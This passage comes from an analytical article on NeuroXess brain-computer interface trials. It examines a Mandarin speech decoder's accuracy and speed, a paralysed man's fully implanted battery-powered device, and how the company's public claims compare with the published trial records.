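| 下 *xià* (down) | 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.135 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |

From the brain signal alone, the system would output "shrimp". It also couldn't tell "home" from "add", which get the same score because they sound the same. It uses context to resolve both problems and prints 家 ("home").

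The choice is harder when earlier characters are themselves uncertain, because the language model then has no firm context. The system handles this with a beam search. It considers the top ten candidates for each character, which for a five-character sentence would give 100,000 possible sequences. To avoid scoring them all, the search builds sentences one character at a time and keeps only a limited number of the best partial sentences at each step. A character that first ranked second can therefore end up in the chosen sentence if later characters support it.

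### Five sentences on the last day

In the live test on day 11, the participant read a set of five fixed sentences aloud six times. Character accuracy was 61.5% from the brain signal alone and 73.1% with the language model.

Earlier Mandarin studies with surface electrodes decoded the recordings afterwards. Decoding speech while the person is speaking is harder because the software can use only data that have already arrived, and nobody can clean them up by hand. For this reason, Sergey Stavisky, who works on speech decoders at the University of California, Davis, called the result "genuine progress", according to Pandaily.

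The test was nevertheless very small. Qian and colleagues give 99% confidence intervals of 50.0% to 73.1% without the language model and 61.5% to 80.8% with it. These percentages match 13, 19, 16 and 21 correct characters out of 26, so the five sentences probably had 26 characters between them. This total is inferred because the paper's main text does not give one. If it is right, she read 156 characters in the whole test, and the language model's improvement of 11.6 percentage points came to three more correct characters in a typical round.

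It is also unclear whether the language model was trained on those sentences. In the results, Qian and colleagues describe its training material as a Mandarin corpus of everyday expressions and commands, but in the methods they write that it consisted of the predefined sentences used in the experiment. If the methods section is correct, the model was probably trained on the same sentences it helped decode. After two correct characters, there would often have been only one way to continue, and 73.1% would then be much too optimistic for free conversation.

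The 61.5% accuracy without the language model is more informative, but it also needs careful interpretation. If the decoder got the sound right about half the time and then picked at random among two or three characters, its accuracy would be closer to 20% than to 61.5%. So the live task must have been easier than decoding open-ended Mandarin. Fine-tuning on sentences would have helped, especially if the five sentences in the live task were among those she had read on earlier days. The dictionary may also have listed few homophones or put the most common character first.

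*Brain-to-Language Decoding* distinguishes between testing a decoder on new recordings of familiar material, which shows that it can handle fresh brain activity, and testing it on unfamiliar material, which is the only way to show that it can handle new sentences. The live test used new recordings of familiar material. The syllable results make it reasonable to expect that the system could also produce sentences it had never encountered, but nobody knows how accurately.

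### What 49.7 characters per minute measures

The system's speeds were 56.7 characters per minute without the language model and 49.7 with it. The team calculated them from the system's latency, the time it took to process a character (1.06 and 1.21 seconds, respectively), so they don't measure how fast she communicated.

The one-second block of brain activity accounts for most of that time. People's Daily and Pandaily both report a delay of 65 milliseconds per syllable, which must be the computing time after the block is complete. The total of 1.065 seconds per syllable gives about 56 characters per minute, very close to the published figure.

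She was reading more slowly than the calculated speeds. She averaged about 30 characters a minute in the character task and kept a similar pace in the live test, so text can't have appeared much faster than that. At 73.1% accuracy, that is roughly 22 correct characters a minute. Even at the calculated speeds, the language model hardly changed the number of correct characters per minute, which was about 35 without it and 36 with it, because it improved accuracy but took more time. Most users would probably still prefer the slower, more accurate text, since correcting errors also takes time.

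Wexler describes the system as about five times slower than a typical Chinese speaker. The networks can produce only one output per one-second block, and at normal speed each block would contain about four syllables, so faster computers would not close the gap. A faster version would need shorter blocks or a decoder that can separate overlapping syllables.

### A robotic hand, an avatar and a chatbot

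The team also connected the decoded text to other software and hardware. The participant could choose a function from a fixed menu on the screen and then use her decoded speech to operate it. The character accuracy rate was 78.3% when she controlled a robotic hand, 76.9% when a digital avatar spoke her words and 65.4% when she exchanged messages with a chatbot. (The avatar and chatbot figures would also fit 26 characters, with 20 and 17 correct.)

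Commands for the robotic hand were one to three characters long and counted as correct only if every character was right. By this stricter measure, accuracy was 54.0%. That is roughly in line with the 78.3% accuracy per character, which would make about 61% of two-character commands and 48% of three-character commands correct.

So nearly half of her commands failed, which would be exhausting in daily use and possibly dangerous with a device that can move. The obvious remedy is to choose commands that sound very different and have the decoder pick from that short list. That would probably raise the accuracy a good deal, but it would give up the open vocabulary that makes syllable decoding attractive.

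At 73.1% accuracy per character, a five-character sentence would be completely correct only about one time in five if the errors were independent, though a reader could often still guess the meaning.

The system uses two separate language models, which has caused some confusion. The 3-gram model is part of the decoder and helps choose each character. The chatbot is a large language model that receives the finished text, as it would from a keyboard, and writes a reply. It has no access to the brain signals and does not affect the accuracy figures.

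A sensible reply from the chatbot is weak evidence that the speech was decoded accurately. Large language models are good at guessing what a garbled message was supposed to mean, so a conversation can go smoothly even when a third of the characters are wrong.

The 3-gram model was small, but models of the same family are still common in the best English decoders. In *Do Speech BCIs Need Larger Models?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a 5-gram model, which scores each word based on the four before it, and reduced the word error rate from 5.2% to 1.6% on recordings of one participant's attempted speech. A large language model could use more of the sentence to choose between homophones. Yuan and colleagues use one in their Mandarin decoder for this purpose, but Qian and colleagues did not.

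### Finding the start of a silent syllable

For patients who can't speak because their speech muscles are paralysed, the most serious limitation is that the decoder used a microphone recording of the participant's voice to detect when each syllable began. The recording also showed that there was a syllable to decode, so the system never had to distinguish speech from silence or determine how many characters she had said.

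Qian and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say they did not have time to finish building onset detection from brain signals into the live system by the last day of recording. They have since developed a version that doesn't need the microphone. It analyzes 150 milliseconds of high-gamma activity at a time, reduces the channels to 50 combined measures and calculates the probability that a syllable is starting. If the probability stays above 0.45 for 140 milliseconds, it marks an onset.

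This takes 210 milliseconds in all, but it needn't slow the decoder down, because the system has to wait until 700 milliseconds after the onset anyway and can keep the earlier activity in memory. Accuracy is a bigger concern. The team trained the networks on blocks lined up precisely with the sound, so a detector that was often 100 milliseconds early or late would shift the activity away from the patterns in the training data, and one that missed a syllable would leave out a character.

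The team tested the new detector on recordings from the Mandarin participant and a second epilepsy patient. Qian and colleagues report that it remained reliable during covert, or silent, speech. This partly answers the objection, since it shows that the start of a syllable can be detected without sound and in more than one person. It doesn't show that the networks can identify which syllable a person is silently articulating, and the 71.2% and 73.1% figures both come from one woman speaking aloud.

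Qian and colleagues call the reliance on a single participant a major challenge. They suggest combining data from many people, with each electrode's position mapped onto a standard brain, so that a new patient would need only brief individual training. They also want to try the method in people who have lost their speech to ALS or a stroke. According to People's Daily, the team next plans to decode silent speech in real time through a fully wireless implant that can stay in the body.

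## October to December 2025: a paralysed man controls a computer and home devices

On 30 October 2025, Mao and Chen's team at Huashan Hospital implanted a NeuroXess device in a 28-year-old man who had been unable to move below the shoulders for eight years because of a high spinal cord injury. 郜 reported the date in Xinmin Evening News.

The spinal-injury participant has the kind of paralysis NeuroXess wants to treat, and his implant runs on its own battery, so he could show something that the company's epilepsy trials could not. The first motor participant could probably still move her hands, and her trial lasted a month.

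Most of what is known about his first weeks comes from a company announcement on 13 December 2025 and from remarks that Mao and Tao Hu made around that time. The company made the announcement at a forum hosted by the Tianqiao and Chrissy Chen Institute, one of its backers.

### The first six weeks

He moved from intensive care to a general ward the day after the operation. On the fifth day the team switched on the implant, and he controlled a computer cursor in that first session. According to Pandaily's *One of Only Two Worldwide, a First in China* (2025), he browsed the web, clicked precisely and played videos that day, and in later sessions controlled a wheelchair and played video games.

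Some reports confuse the timing of these stages. *Paralysed man controls devices with his mind* (Farrant, 2025) dates the wheelchair, games and smart-home control to about six weeks after surgery, but its subheading gives day five for all of them. *Mind-machine tech leaps from lab to life, powering up future industry* (Xinhua, 2025) counts the five days from the start of training instead of from the operation. 郜 mentions two months of training, although the forum took place only 44 days after the surgery.

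The man controlled a cursor in his first session, but a participant in another study gained control faster. *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click* (Singer-Clark, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports that a man with ALS reached his first target 40 seconds after he started using a cursor BCI. The first session in Shanghai does suggest that the team had put the electrodes in a useful place, and that their participant's cortex still produced readable movement signals after eight years of paralysis.

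By mid-December he was shopping online and operating smart-home devices. Mao said he could win at Mario Kart against the computer and at Snake against other people online. He could also move each of his fingers with an air-powered glove and control a humanoid robot.

He also beat Tao in a coin-grabbing game. 郜 suggests that this is because a BCI skips the nerves and muscles that a signal normally has to pass through, but it is more likely that the participant had practised a lot. A command takes only about a fiftieth of a second to travel from the cortex to the muscles of the hand, and a decoder usually needs longer than that to collect and smooth the brain signal.

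### From an attempted movement to a lamp

NeuroXess has not published a description of his decoder. Most cursor BCIs work in a similar way, though, and Singer-Clark and colleagues describe theirs in detail. (Their participant had piercing electrodes in the speech part of the motor cortex, so the signals were different.)

To train the decoder, the researchers showed him a ring of eight targets with a ninth in the centre. One target turned green, and he tried to move the cursor towards it, for example by imagining his right hand on a mouse. At first the computer moved the cursor by itself. The software had the target's position, so it could pair each moment of brain activity with the direction he was presumably trying to go.

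The software refitted the decoder every two or three seconds and measured the angle between the decoder's predicted direction and the true one. Random guessing would be off by 90 degrees on average. When the average error fell below 80 degrees, the software gave him partial control, and at 60 degrees he had full control.

After training, a typical rule for turning brain activity into cursor velocity is

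$$v_t = \alpha\,v_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\beta\,D f_t$$

where $f_t$ is the latest list of activity measurements and $D$ is a table of trained weights that converts the list into horizontal and vertical movement. The setting $\beta$ controls the cursor's speed, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the previous velocity carries over. Singer-Clark and colleagues updated the velocity every 10 milliseconds with $\alpha$ at about 0.9, which spreads the response over roughly a tenth of a second. This makes the cursor steadier but slightly slower to react.

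Clicking needs a second decoder, which detects a different attempted movement, such as closing the right hand. Together, the two decoders replace a mouse. In *Cortical control of a tablet computer by people with paralysis*, three participants used an ordinary tablet that received their decoded brain activity as if it came from a Bluetooth mouse. They could use unmodified apps to send email, browse the web and play the piano.

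NeuroXess's XessOS software connects the decoder to the screen and to other devices. If the participant wants a light on, he can steer the cursor to the lamp's button and click, and the software sends the lamp an ordinary electronic command, much as a phone app would. (The first motor participant also controlled smart-home devices through XessOS, in 2024.)

Decoding the wish for light itself would require many recordings of his brain activity while he wanted the lamp on, and many more while he wanted something else or was only thinking about the lamp. Researchers would then have to repeat the process for the fan. Nothing in the December accounts suggests that NeuroXess tried this.

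The same attempted hand movement can switch on a lamp or order groceries, depending on where the cursor is. Adding an appliance requires a new button but no new brain recordings. This makes the system flexible, but it also means that a long list of controllable devices is weaker evidence of the implant's decoding ability than it looks.

The user also needs a screen in view, and turning on a lamp two menus deep takes three correct clicks. A wrong click is harmless if it turns on the wrong lamp, but it could be expensive in a shopping app and dangerous when steering a wheelchair.

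The wheelchair, glove and robot are harder to judge because the reports do not explain how he controlled them. He might have steered the wheelchair continuously or clicked on arrows. Xinhua describes his control of each finger as precise and independent. If he tried to bend a particular finger and the glove bent that one, the decoder was distinguishing between finger movements, which is harder than moving a cursor. If he picked the finger from a menu, the glove required no more decoding than a home appliance.

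The humanoid robot raises a similar question. Xu's *China completes first clinical case of fully implanted, battery-powered brain-computer interface* describes the robots the system can connect to as "AI-driven". Such a robot might need only a command to fetch a cup and could work out the movements itself.

### Electrodes on the brain, battery in the chest

Farrant describes a device with electrodes at the brain and a controller, battery, antenna and processor under the skin at the front of the chest. Tao compares this layout to deep brain stimulation, an established treatment for Parkinson's disease in which a cable runs under the skin from the head to a stimulator in the chest.

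*Real-Time Brain-Computer Interface Control of Walking Exoskeleton with Bilateral Sensory Feedback* (2025) describes another group's plan for a similar implant. A unit in the skull would collect signals from surface electrodes, and a cable under the skin would connect it to a unit in the chest.

Pandaily's *Safe, Wireless, and Fully Inside* (2025) describes the NeuroXess participant's electrodes as resting on the brain. That would put them beneath the dura, but the wording may be imprecise.

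The number of electrodes is also uncertain. Farrant gives 64, but Liu's *Shanghai startup NeuroXess takes on Musk's Neuralink with flexible cortical electrode implants* describes the company's array as having 256 channels at a density of 64 per square centimetre, so someone may have mistaken the density for the total. At that density, 64 electrodes would cover about one square centimetre. That would be hard to reconcile with Xu's description of sensors spread over several areas of the cortex, unless the participant's electrodes are more widely spaced. Sixty-four could still be enough to control a cursor, since decoding in the company's Labrador declined only gradually as researchers cut its array down to 36 contacts.

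Farrant also says each electrode is 1% as wide as a human hair, which would be less than a micrometre. The plastic film in Zhou and colleagues' array was about 20 micrometres thick, so the figure may refer to a thin layer of metal inside the film, or it may be wrong.

#### Infection and heat

Tao argues that a cable passing through the skin leaves a permanent opening for bacteria, while an implant with wireless power and data needs no opening. The researchers behind the walking exoskeleton favour a fully implanted design for the same reason. *NeuroXess Achieves Milestone With China’s First Battery-Integrated Brain Chip Implant* (Qian, 2025) reports a stronger claim from Tao, that the design fundamentally eliminates infection risks. The design removes one important source of infection, but bacteria can still get in during surgery, and any implanted object gives them a surface to grow on.

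NeuroXess put the battery in the chest because of heat. Tao told 郜 that a phone can warm by several degrees or more while charging, and that a rise of over 2°C in the brain would cause shock. The claim about shock, as reported, is too strong, because a fever of 39°C warms the brain by about as much and most people do not go into shock. But sustained heating of one spot can still damage tissue, so it makes sense to put the warmest parts of the device in the chest, where skin and muscle tolerate warmth better than the brain does.

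Tao contrasted this with Neuralink, which keeps its battery in the head. He said that Neuralink limits the heat by compressing its data in a way that loses some information. The comparison leaves out that the two companies record different signals. Neuralink's electrodes pierce the cortex to detect the brief electrical spikes of neurons, which researchers commonly sample 30,000 times a second. NeuroXess's surface implant records high-gamma activity, which requires only several hundred samples a second, so it can send all the signal it needs with much less data, wherever the battery is.

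A battery in the chest is also easier to replace. Tao argued that patients would accept another operation on the chest more readily than one on the skull. Surgeons could replace a worn-out battery or an outdated processor through the chest, but they would still have to reopen the skull to replace faulty electrodes.

#### The price of a longer cable

The design requires surgeons to make a pocket in the chest and run a cable up through the neck. The neck bends constantly, and cables for deep brain stimulation sometimes break, pull tight under the skin or wear through it. An infection that starts in the chest pocket can spread along the cable towards the head.

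Interference picked up by a long cable may be a problem. A BCI's signals are a few thousandths of a volt at most and come from dozens of electrodes, whereas a deep brain stimulator sends fairly strong pulses to a handful of contacts. Amplifying and combining the signals near the brain would avoid the interference problem, but would put some of the heat-producing electronics back in the head. NeuroXess has not said publicly how it handles this in his implant.

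The implant may also prevent patients from having MRI scans. NeuroXess's later trial of a fully implanted, wireless BCI excludes anyone due to have an MRI while the device is in place, according to TrialX's *A Clinical Study of a Fully Implanted, Wireless and Functional BCI*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. The exclusion could be a precaution rather than a response to a known danger. But doctors use MRI to investigate new problems after a spinal injury, so this is a serious restriction for these patients.

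#### Two hours of charging

The participant charges the battery wirelessly through the skin with an external pad. Tao said in December 2025 that two hours of charging was enough for a day's training, which at the time was one hour in the morning and one in the afternoon.

That is two hours of charging for two hours of use. Tao also said that the industry's minimum standard is for charging to take no longer than use, so on these figures the implant only just meets it. The battery may have had plenty of charge left after each day's training, but the reports do not include this. If little was left, someone using the device for 12 hours a day would have to spend the other 12 charging it. The participant asked for longer sessions and harder games.

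NeuroXess calls the product "triple-full", meaning fully implanted, fully wireless and fully functional. Earlier participants wore headgear tethered to equipment by power and data cords, so a fully implanted, wireless device is an improvement. Qian exaggerates when he says patients can do without any external equipment, because the paralysed man still needs a charger and something to receive the signals. In the company's general design, equipment outside the body also decodes the signals.

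"Fully functional" is the vaguest of the three. The December announcement also mentioned progress in decoding speech, but none of the reports describes speech decoding in this man.

The company also calls the device China's first BCI with a built-in battery and the world's second. The world ranking depends on which devices are counted. In 2015, surgeons in Utrecht implanted a BCI in a woman with ALS, placing electrodes beneath the dura and a battery-powered unit in her chest. That system was much simpler and slower, but it used the same basic layout.

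### What 5.2 bits per second means

Mao told Yicai that after systematic training the participant reached 5.2 bits per second in standard tests. This is the only figure for the participant's performance that NeuroXess or the hospital released in 2025.

The usual test comes from work with monkeys. *Single-trial dynamics of motor cortex and their applications to brain-machine interfaces* describes a six-by-six grid of squares that imitates a keyboard. The computer marks one square as the target, but the animal can select any of the 36, so it can make mistakes, and a correct choice conveys information.

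Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2017), in *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*, used the same kind of grid with three people and calculated their scores as

$$\text{bit rate} = \frac{\log_2(N-1)\times(S-F)}{T}$$

where $S-F$ is the net number of correct selections among $N$ targets in $T$ seconds. This is the measure that Zhou and colleagues used for the 19-year-old with epilepsy, except that they had $N$ in place of $N-1$. Subtracting one presumably sets aside a target as a backspace key for undoing mistakes. With hundreds of targets the difference is tiny.

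With 36 targets, each net correct selection is worth $\log_2 35$, or about 5.13 bits. A score of 5.2 bits per second therefore works out as

$$\frac{5.2}{5.13}\times 60 \approx 61$$

net correct selections a minute. That could mean 61 correct selections and no mistakes, or 71 correct and 10 wrong.

Larger grids give more bits per selection, so the same score requires fewer selections:

| Number of targets | Where researchers have used such a grid | Bits per selection | Net correct selections a minute at 5.2 bits per second |
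|---|---|---|---|
| 36 (6 × 6) | Pandarinath and colleagues | 5.13 | 61 |
| 81 (9 × 9) | Pandarinath and colleagues | 6.32 | 49 |
| 196 (14 × 14) | Singer-Clark and colleagues | 7.61 | 41 |
| 255 | Zhou and colleagues | 7.99 | 39 |
| 1,225 (35 × 35) | Neuralink | 10.26 | 30 |

The last grid is the one in Neuralink's *Play Webgrid*, an online version of the company's own test. Neuralink's score also depends on the number of click types, such as left and right clicks, so it does not measure pointing ability alone.

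The December reports don't give the size of the grid used by the participant with the spinal injury. If it was the 255-target grid from the company's earlier study, he made about 39 net correct selections a minute, compared with about 31 for the 19-year-old at his best. That would be a good result for someone with long-standing paralysis, but the grid size is a guess.

As with the 19-year-old, the choice of grid can change a person's score. One of Pandarinath and colleagues' participants, a 63-year-old man with a spinal injury, averaged 3.7 bits per second on the 36-target grid and 4.16 on the 81-target one. His score was higher on the larger grid even though, by the formula, he made fewer net selections a minute, about 39 compared with 43.

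Pandaily's report of 29 December describes 5.2 as a peak. A peak can be close to the average, as it was for Singer-Clark and colleagues' participant, who averaged 2.90 with a best of 3.16. But without the number of runs, nobody can tell whether 5.2 was typical for the NeuroXess participant.

Xinhua reports that he had matched "Neuralink's benchmark" by day 17, but doesn't give the benchmark or his score that day. Neuralink reports scores of over 10 bits per second for its participants, so the benchmark can't have been Neuralink's best figure if his peak was 5.2.

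Xu says 5.2 bits per second is enough to select dozens of characters or commands a minute. That is true for every grid in the table if "characters" means keys on a keyboard. Chinese characters would take longer, because someone typing in pinyin usually enters several letters and then picks the character from a list. At 61 selections a minute and four selections per character, the man could write about 15 Chinese characters a minute, or more with predictive text. These figures are unrelated to the Mandarin participant's speed, which came from decoding syllables she spoke aloud.

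Real tasks are also slower than the test because the user has to read menus and decide what to do. In Pandarinath and colleagues' study, a woman with ALS typed 31.6 correct characters a minute when copying sentences, but 24.4 when answering questions in her own words.

### One patient and two months of follow-up

By early December 2026, no paper about the spinal-injury participant seems to have appeared in PubMed, the main index of medical research, or as a preprint. A paper would normally give the electrodes' exact position, the training procedure and the results of every test session, including the poor ones.

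It should also give the level and completeness of his injury, because people described as paralysed can have some movement left. The 63-year-old in Pandarinath and colleagues' study had a severe neck injury but could weakly bend his left elbow and fingers. Remaining movement might not affect the result much, though. The woman with ALS in the same study could still move her fingers, and she averaged 2.2 bits per second both when she moved freely and when she kept her hand as still as she could.

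The only safety result from 2025 is Pandaily's statement that there were no infections or device failures in the two months after surgery. This is encouraging because infection is a risk soon after surgery. But opening the skull can also cause bleeding, seizures and headaches, which Pandaily does not mention. Two months is also too short to show whether the cable will withstand years of neck movement or whether scar tissue will weaken the signal.

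The December reports do not establish that he was using the system in his own home, although Pandaily calls control of a smart home "a daily reality" for him. Xinhua found him playing Mario Kart in a hospital ward, and he trained for two hours a day. There is no figure for use at home, and the reports don't record how long he could use the system without a technician or how often the decoder needed recalibrating.

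Recalibration could make a large difference to daily life. Pandarinath and colleagues wanted to measure peak performance, so they recalibrated or corrected the decoder before each set of short runs. At first, the cursor of one participant, a 54-year-old man with ALS, had begun to drift to one side within tens of minutes. A score from a two-minute test is therefore little evidence of whether someone can still turn off the lights at the end of the day.

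Results also vary a lot between people. With the same general approach and the same 36-target grid, the 54-year-old averaged 1.4 bits per second and the 63-year-old 3.7. The 54-year-old selected targets by holding the cursor over them, because he died before the team could try the click decoder with him. The next person to receive a NeuroXess implant could do much better or worse than the first.

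Tao said in December that the company had carried out 54 human implantations, including this one. Xu describes them as early, exploratory cases, done mainly for research and to improve the system. They gave surgeons practice and the company data, but not all of them tested this device. The spinal-injury participant was the first person to receive the battery-powered version, and the December reports include no results from anyone else who had it.

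## May 2026: the public claims and the trial records

Nature's report in May 2026 brought the two results to far more readers than the company's announcements and the Chinese press had. Bigger claims about NeuroXess were already circulating: that its system turned thought directly into speech, that large AI models did the decoding, that patients might soon communicate faster than people talk, and that the company had done more than 50 human implantations.

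In fairness to NeuroXess, an early trial tests whether surgeons can place a device safely and whether its signal contains enough information to decode. One patient can provide much of the answer to the second question, and it would be unreasonable to expect figures for daily use from such a trial.

Tao himself has urged BCI firms to put clinical evidence first and avoid exaggeration, and he told City News Service in November 2025 that "shortcuts can push the field off track". 郜 quotes Mao Ying, who led the spinal-injury participant's trial, as saying in December that the field had taken only a very small step, and that of a thousand BCI companies competing to reach clinical use, few would succeed.

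According to a City News Service profile, NeuroXess under Tao releases results only through clinical data. Several claims in the same profile don't meet that standard.

### Speech "through thought alone"

The profile describes a patient with damaged language areas who in 2024 produced fluent sentences "through thought alone" at nearly half normal speaking speed. This is almost certainly the Mandarin participant, who had a tumour in her language area and received her array that December. She was reading aloud, and her sentences weren't fluent because she paused between characters. The live test used only five sentences.

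A version of the claim is defensible. The system was not simply transcribing her voice, because the microphone supplied the timing of each syllable while the brain signal supplied its identity. At least one patient also did some silent speaking in the later tests of the syllable-start detector. But Qian and colleagues don't claim to have decoded thought. In their introduction, they call decoding internal speech or abstract thought a major challenge, and they leave the brain areas that handle meaning to future systems.

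The loose wording dates from the first announcement. In January 2025 Xinhua described the patients as "using their minds" to operate an avatar and converse with an AI model. Caixin Global (2025) went further and reported that the researchers had asked the woman to think of words and phrases. Most readers would take this to mean that she sat in silence.

Smaller details also vary. Caixin Global gives 147 common syllables where the company gave 142. The Debrief's *China Advances in BCI Race with 50+ Human Implants* repeats a company statement that decoding covered all 418 Mandarin syllables within seven days of surgery. In the published schedule, the participant had worked through 130 syllables by day 7, and the final list had 394. These differences don't change the main result, since every version gives an accuracy of about 71%.

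The recording Tao often uses to introduce the company's work is a harder case. As City News Service describes it, a teacher who cannot speak after a brain injury sits still with her hands in her lap, and a full paragraph of comments for her students appears on a screen within a minute. A cable carries the signals to a chip under the skin near her chest.

If that description is accurate, the result is more important than the published one because it involves a person who has lost her speech. But she doesn't match any participant in the trial records. The Mandarin participant could talk, and her array connected to a unit fixed to her skull. The first person to receive NeuroXess's battery-powered chest implant was the man with the spinal injury, who had his operation 25 days before the profile appeared. The reporter may have combined footage of one patient with a description of the newer product.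 NeuroXess does not seem to have published anything about the teacher, including how accurate her text was.

The difference between reading aloud and silent thought matters a great deal to people with ALS who are following this work, because many people with the disease eventually lose their speech. The published study doesn't show whether the decoder would work after that. Tao told 郜 about a group chat of people with ALS who wanted to know whether the new implant would work for them and how many hospitals were running trials. He said he was moved by patients who would try it for even a 1% chance.

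### What the AI models do

Pandaily reported in December 2025 that NeuroXess had "deeply integrated" foundation models into its system and achieved breakthroughs in real-time speech decoding. Foundation models, such as large language models, are large networks trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. In China Daily's *NeuroXess eyes mass BCI production with new unit coming online in H2*, Tao called large AI models an "operating system upgrade" for BCIs. Neither article gives a measurement of what the models add.

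It is also unclear which job they do. A large network trained on many people's brain recordings could replace the decoder itself. A large language model could choose between characters that sound alike, as the much simpler 3-gram model did in the published study. Or a chatbot could receive the finished text and reply to it, which is the only one of these uses that Qian and colleagues document.

The second use is quite plausible, since Yuan and colleagues have built a Mandarin decoder that works this way. To show that the language model helps, NeuroXess would need to report accuracy with and without it on sentences new to the system.

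China Daily lists the Mandarin result among the milestones that NeuroXess reached by using AI, and says the system decoded 71.5% of syllables "without assistance from a language model". Both statements can be true because the AI was a fairly small neural network that the team trained on one woman's recordings, rather than a language model.

Tao makes the more ambitious claim that AI lets a decoder "generalize across patients" and so avoids long calibration for each new person. Qian and colleagues present such a shared model as future work. They report testing only one part of their system in a second person, the detector for the start of a syllable.

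Their results do provide a baseline for judging a shared model. The Mandarin decoder reached about 20% accuracy after five readings of each syllable, or a little over an hour of training at the participant's pace. A decoder that had learned from earlier patients should do much better after an hour with a new patient. As of May 2026, NeuroXess doesn't appear to have published such a test.

### From 300 words to 300 characters a minute

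In December 2025 Tao said that natural speech averages about 150 words a minute and that BCIs combined with AI models could eventually let patients communicate at roughly 300. Xu likewise reported the higher rate as a future possibility.

A decoder that follows the movements of speech can't produce words faster than the patient articulates them, so reaching 300 words a minute would require articulating at twice the normal speed. More probably, the AI would expand a few decoded words into whole sentences. That could be very useful to someone who communicates slowly, but it would add to He and colleagues' worry about who is the author of the text.

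About six months later, a similar number appeared as an achievement. China Daily reported that patients in Shanghai and Fuzhou had held what NeuroXess called the first long-distance "thought conversation", in a 2025 trial with Huashan Hospital, and that the system had produced text at over 300 Chinese characters a minute. (VOI's *NeuroXess Prepares Mass Production of BCI* dates the China Daily report to 11 June 2026, so this claim came after Nature's article.)

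The report gives no accuracy figure and doesn't specify whether the patients spoke aloud, articulated silently or chose from prepared sentences. The year is also uncertain, because City News Service had earlier dated a remote conversation between two users to 2024. No hospital statement or journal paper about the conversation seems to be available.

| Speed | Source | What it refers to | Accuracy |
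|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 characters a minute | Qian and colleagues | The Mandarin participant's reading pace | 73.1% in the live test, with the language model |
| 49.7 characters a minute | Qian and colleagues | A rate calculated from processing time in the same test | 73.1% |
| "Nearly half" normal speech | City News Service | A patient's sentences in 2024 | Not given |
| About 300 words a minute | Xu | Tao's forecast | Does not apply |
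| Over 300 characters a minute | China Daily | The Shanghai–Fuzhou conversation | Not given |

Words and characters are easy to confuse here. China Daily calls 300 characters a minute roughly twice the pace of ordinary speech, which implies that people speak about 150 characters a minute, but Tao gave 150 as a figure for words. Wexler puts the published system at about five times slower than a typical Chinese speaker, which implies a normal pace of around 250 characters a minute. On that basis, 300 characters a minute is only about a fifth faster than ordinary speech. It would also fall well short of the forecast of 300 words a minute, which is some 450 characters because a Chinese word averages about one and a half.

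The "nearly half" claim has a similar problem. If normal speech is 250 characters a minute, the published rate of 49.7 is a fifth of normal speed, and she read at about an eighth. Even if normal speech were only 150, 49.7 would be a third.

The 300 figure may measure the software's speed. A computer that takes 200 milliseconds to process each character can in theory handle 300 a minute, however slowly the patient produces them. By the same method, the Mandarin system's computing time of 65 milliseconds per syllable would give more than 900 a minute. This is a guess, but the published rates also came from processing time.

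To decode real conversation at 300 characters a minute, a decoder would have to separate five syllables in each second of brain activity, whereas the published one extracts a single character from a second. Such a decoder would be a major advance, and it is hard to see why the company would mention it only in one sentence of a newspaper interview. Until NeuroXess publishes the task and the error rate, the best-supported speed for its speech system is still the Mandarin participant's.

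### Who received the 54 implants

Qian gave the December 2025 total as 54 human implantations. Six months later China Daily reported "more than 50 clinical trials", which is a different measure because one trial can include many patients. The number of implantations could also exceed the number of patients, since someone who received two devices could be counted twice.

Neither the company nor Huashan Hospital seems to have published a breakdown of the 54 by illness, device type or length of use. Among the publicly described cases, the three best-documented epilepsy patients had temporary arrays for about a month at most. It isn't clear whether the company also counts tests as short as the one Zhou and colleagues ran during awake brain surgery.

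Only one of the 54 implants is publicly known to have gone to a paralysed person, the spinal-injury participant, and it is also the only one publicly known to be permanent. China Daily also reports that he reached 5.2 bits per second after 17 days of training, and that by early 2026 he was using the implant to make digital payments and write Spring Festival calligraphy. Other recipients may also have been paralysed. Probably few of the other devices, if any, were permanent, because the company presented his as its first fully implanted system with a battery, and its earlier participants wore headgear connected to external equipment.

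By June 2026, there was a second paralysed user. Jiemian News' *NeuroXess completes remote chess test using brain-computer interface* reports a game of Chinese chess between two quadriplegic patients, one in Shanghai and one in Jiangxi, both using the fully implanted system. They moved virtual pieces with the help of a digital chessboard and an exoskeleton glove.

The company emphasised a delay of under 50 milliseconds, but speed hardly matters in a game where players can think for minutes. The report doesn't include how often the system chose the wrong piece or square, which would be a more useful figure.

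The Shanghai player was probably the spinal-injury participant. The Jiangxi player may have had surgery by early April, when Science and Technology Daily (2026) reported a successful BCI operation in the province. NeuroXess and the First Affiliated Hospital of Nanchang University had opened a research ward there the previous October to run large clinical studies. If these identifications are right, two paralysed people were publicly known to have the permanent device when Nature's article appeared.

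At the end of 2025, NeuroXess had one publicly known case of a person with severe paralysis receiving an implant meant to stay in, while Neuralink had at least 12. The Debrief presents China as catching up fast by comparing NeuroXess's 50-plus implants with 12 for Neuralink, which had 21 people enrolled. But the NeuroXess total includes cases that don't meet both criteria, while Neuralink's participants all do.

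The Debrief also reports that fewer than 100 people worldwide have implanted BCIs. That figure can be right only if it excludes the many epilepsy patients who have tested BCIs through temporary electrodes, and it would then probably exclude most of NeuroXess's 54 too.

The 54 operations are still valuable, especially as surgical experience. They could also provide good evidence about short-term safety if the company published every complication. But even if none of the 54 patients had a serious infection, the true rate could still be about 5%, because at that rate there would be about a one in 20 chance of seeing no infections in 54 patients. Implants left in only briefly also provide little evidence about wear, scarring or late infection. In May 2026 the spinal-injury participant, who received the first of the permanent devices, had had it for about six months.

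## 2025 and 2026: results from other implant groups

While NeuroXess moved from tests in epilepsy patients to its first permanent implants, other groups reported results from people who had lost speech or movement. The best scores come from U.S. groups using electrodes that pierce the cortex.

As He and colleagues point out, error rates from different studies can be compared only if the studies used the same kind of sentences, vocabulary and task, which they rarely do. In 2023, for example, a team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) decoded speech at 78 words a minute with electrodes on the brain's surface, while Willett's group reached 62 with electrodes inserted into the brain. But according to *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, the UCSF system chose from 1,024 words and Willett's from 125,000.

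### Nineteen months of speech at home

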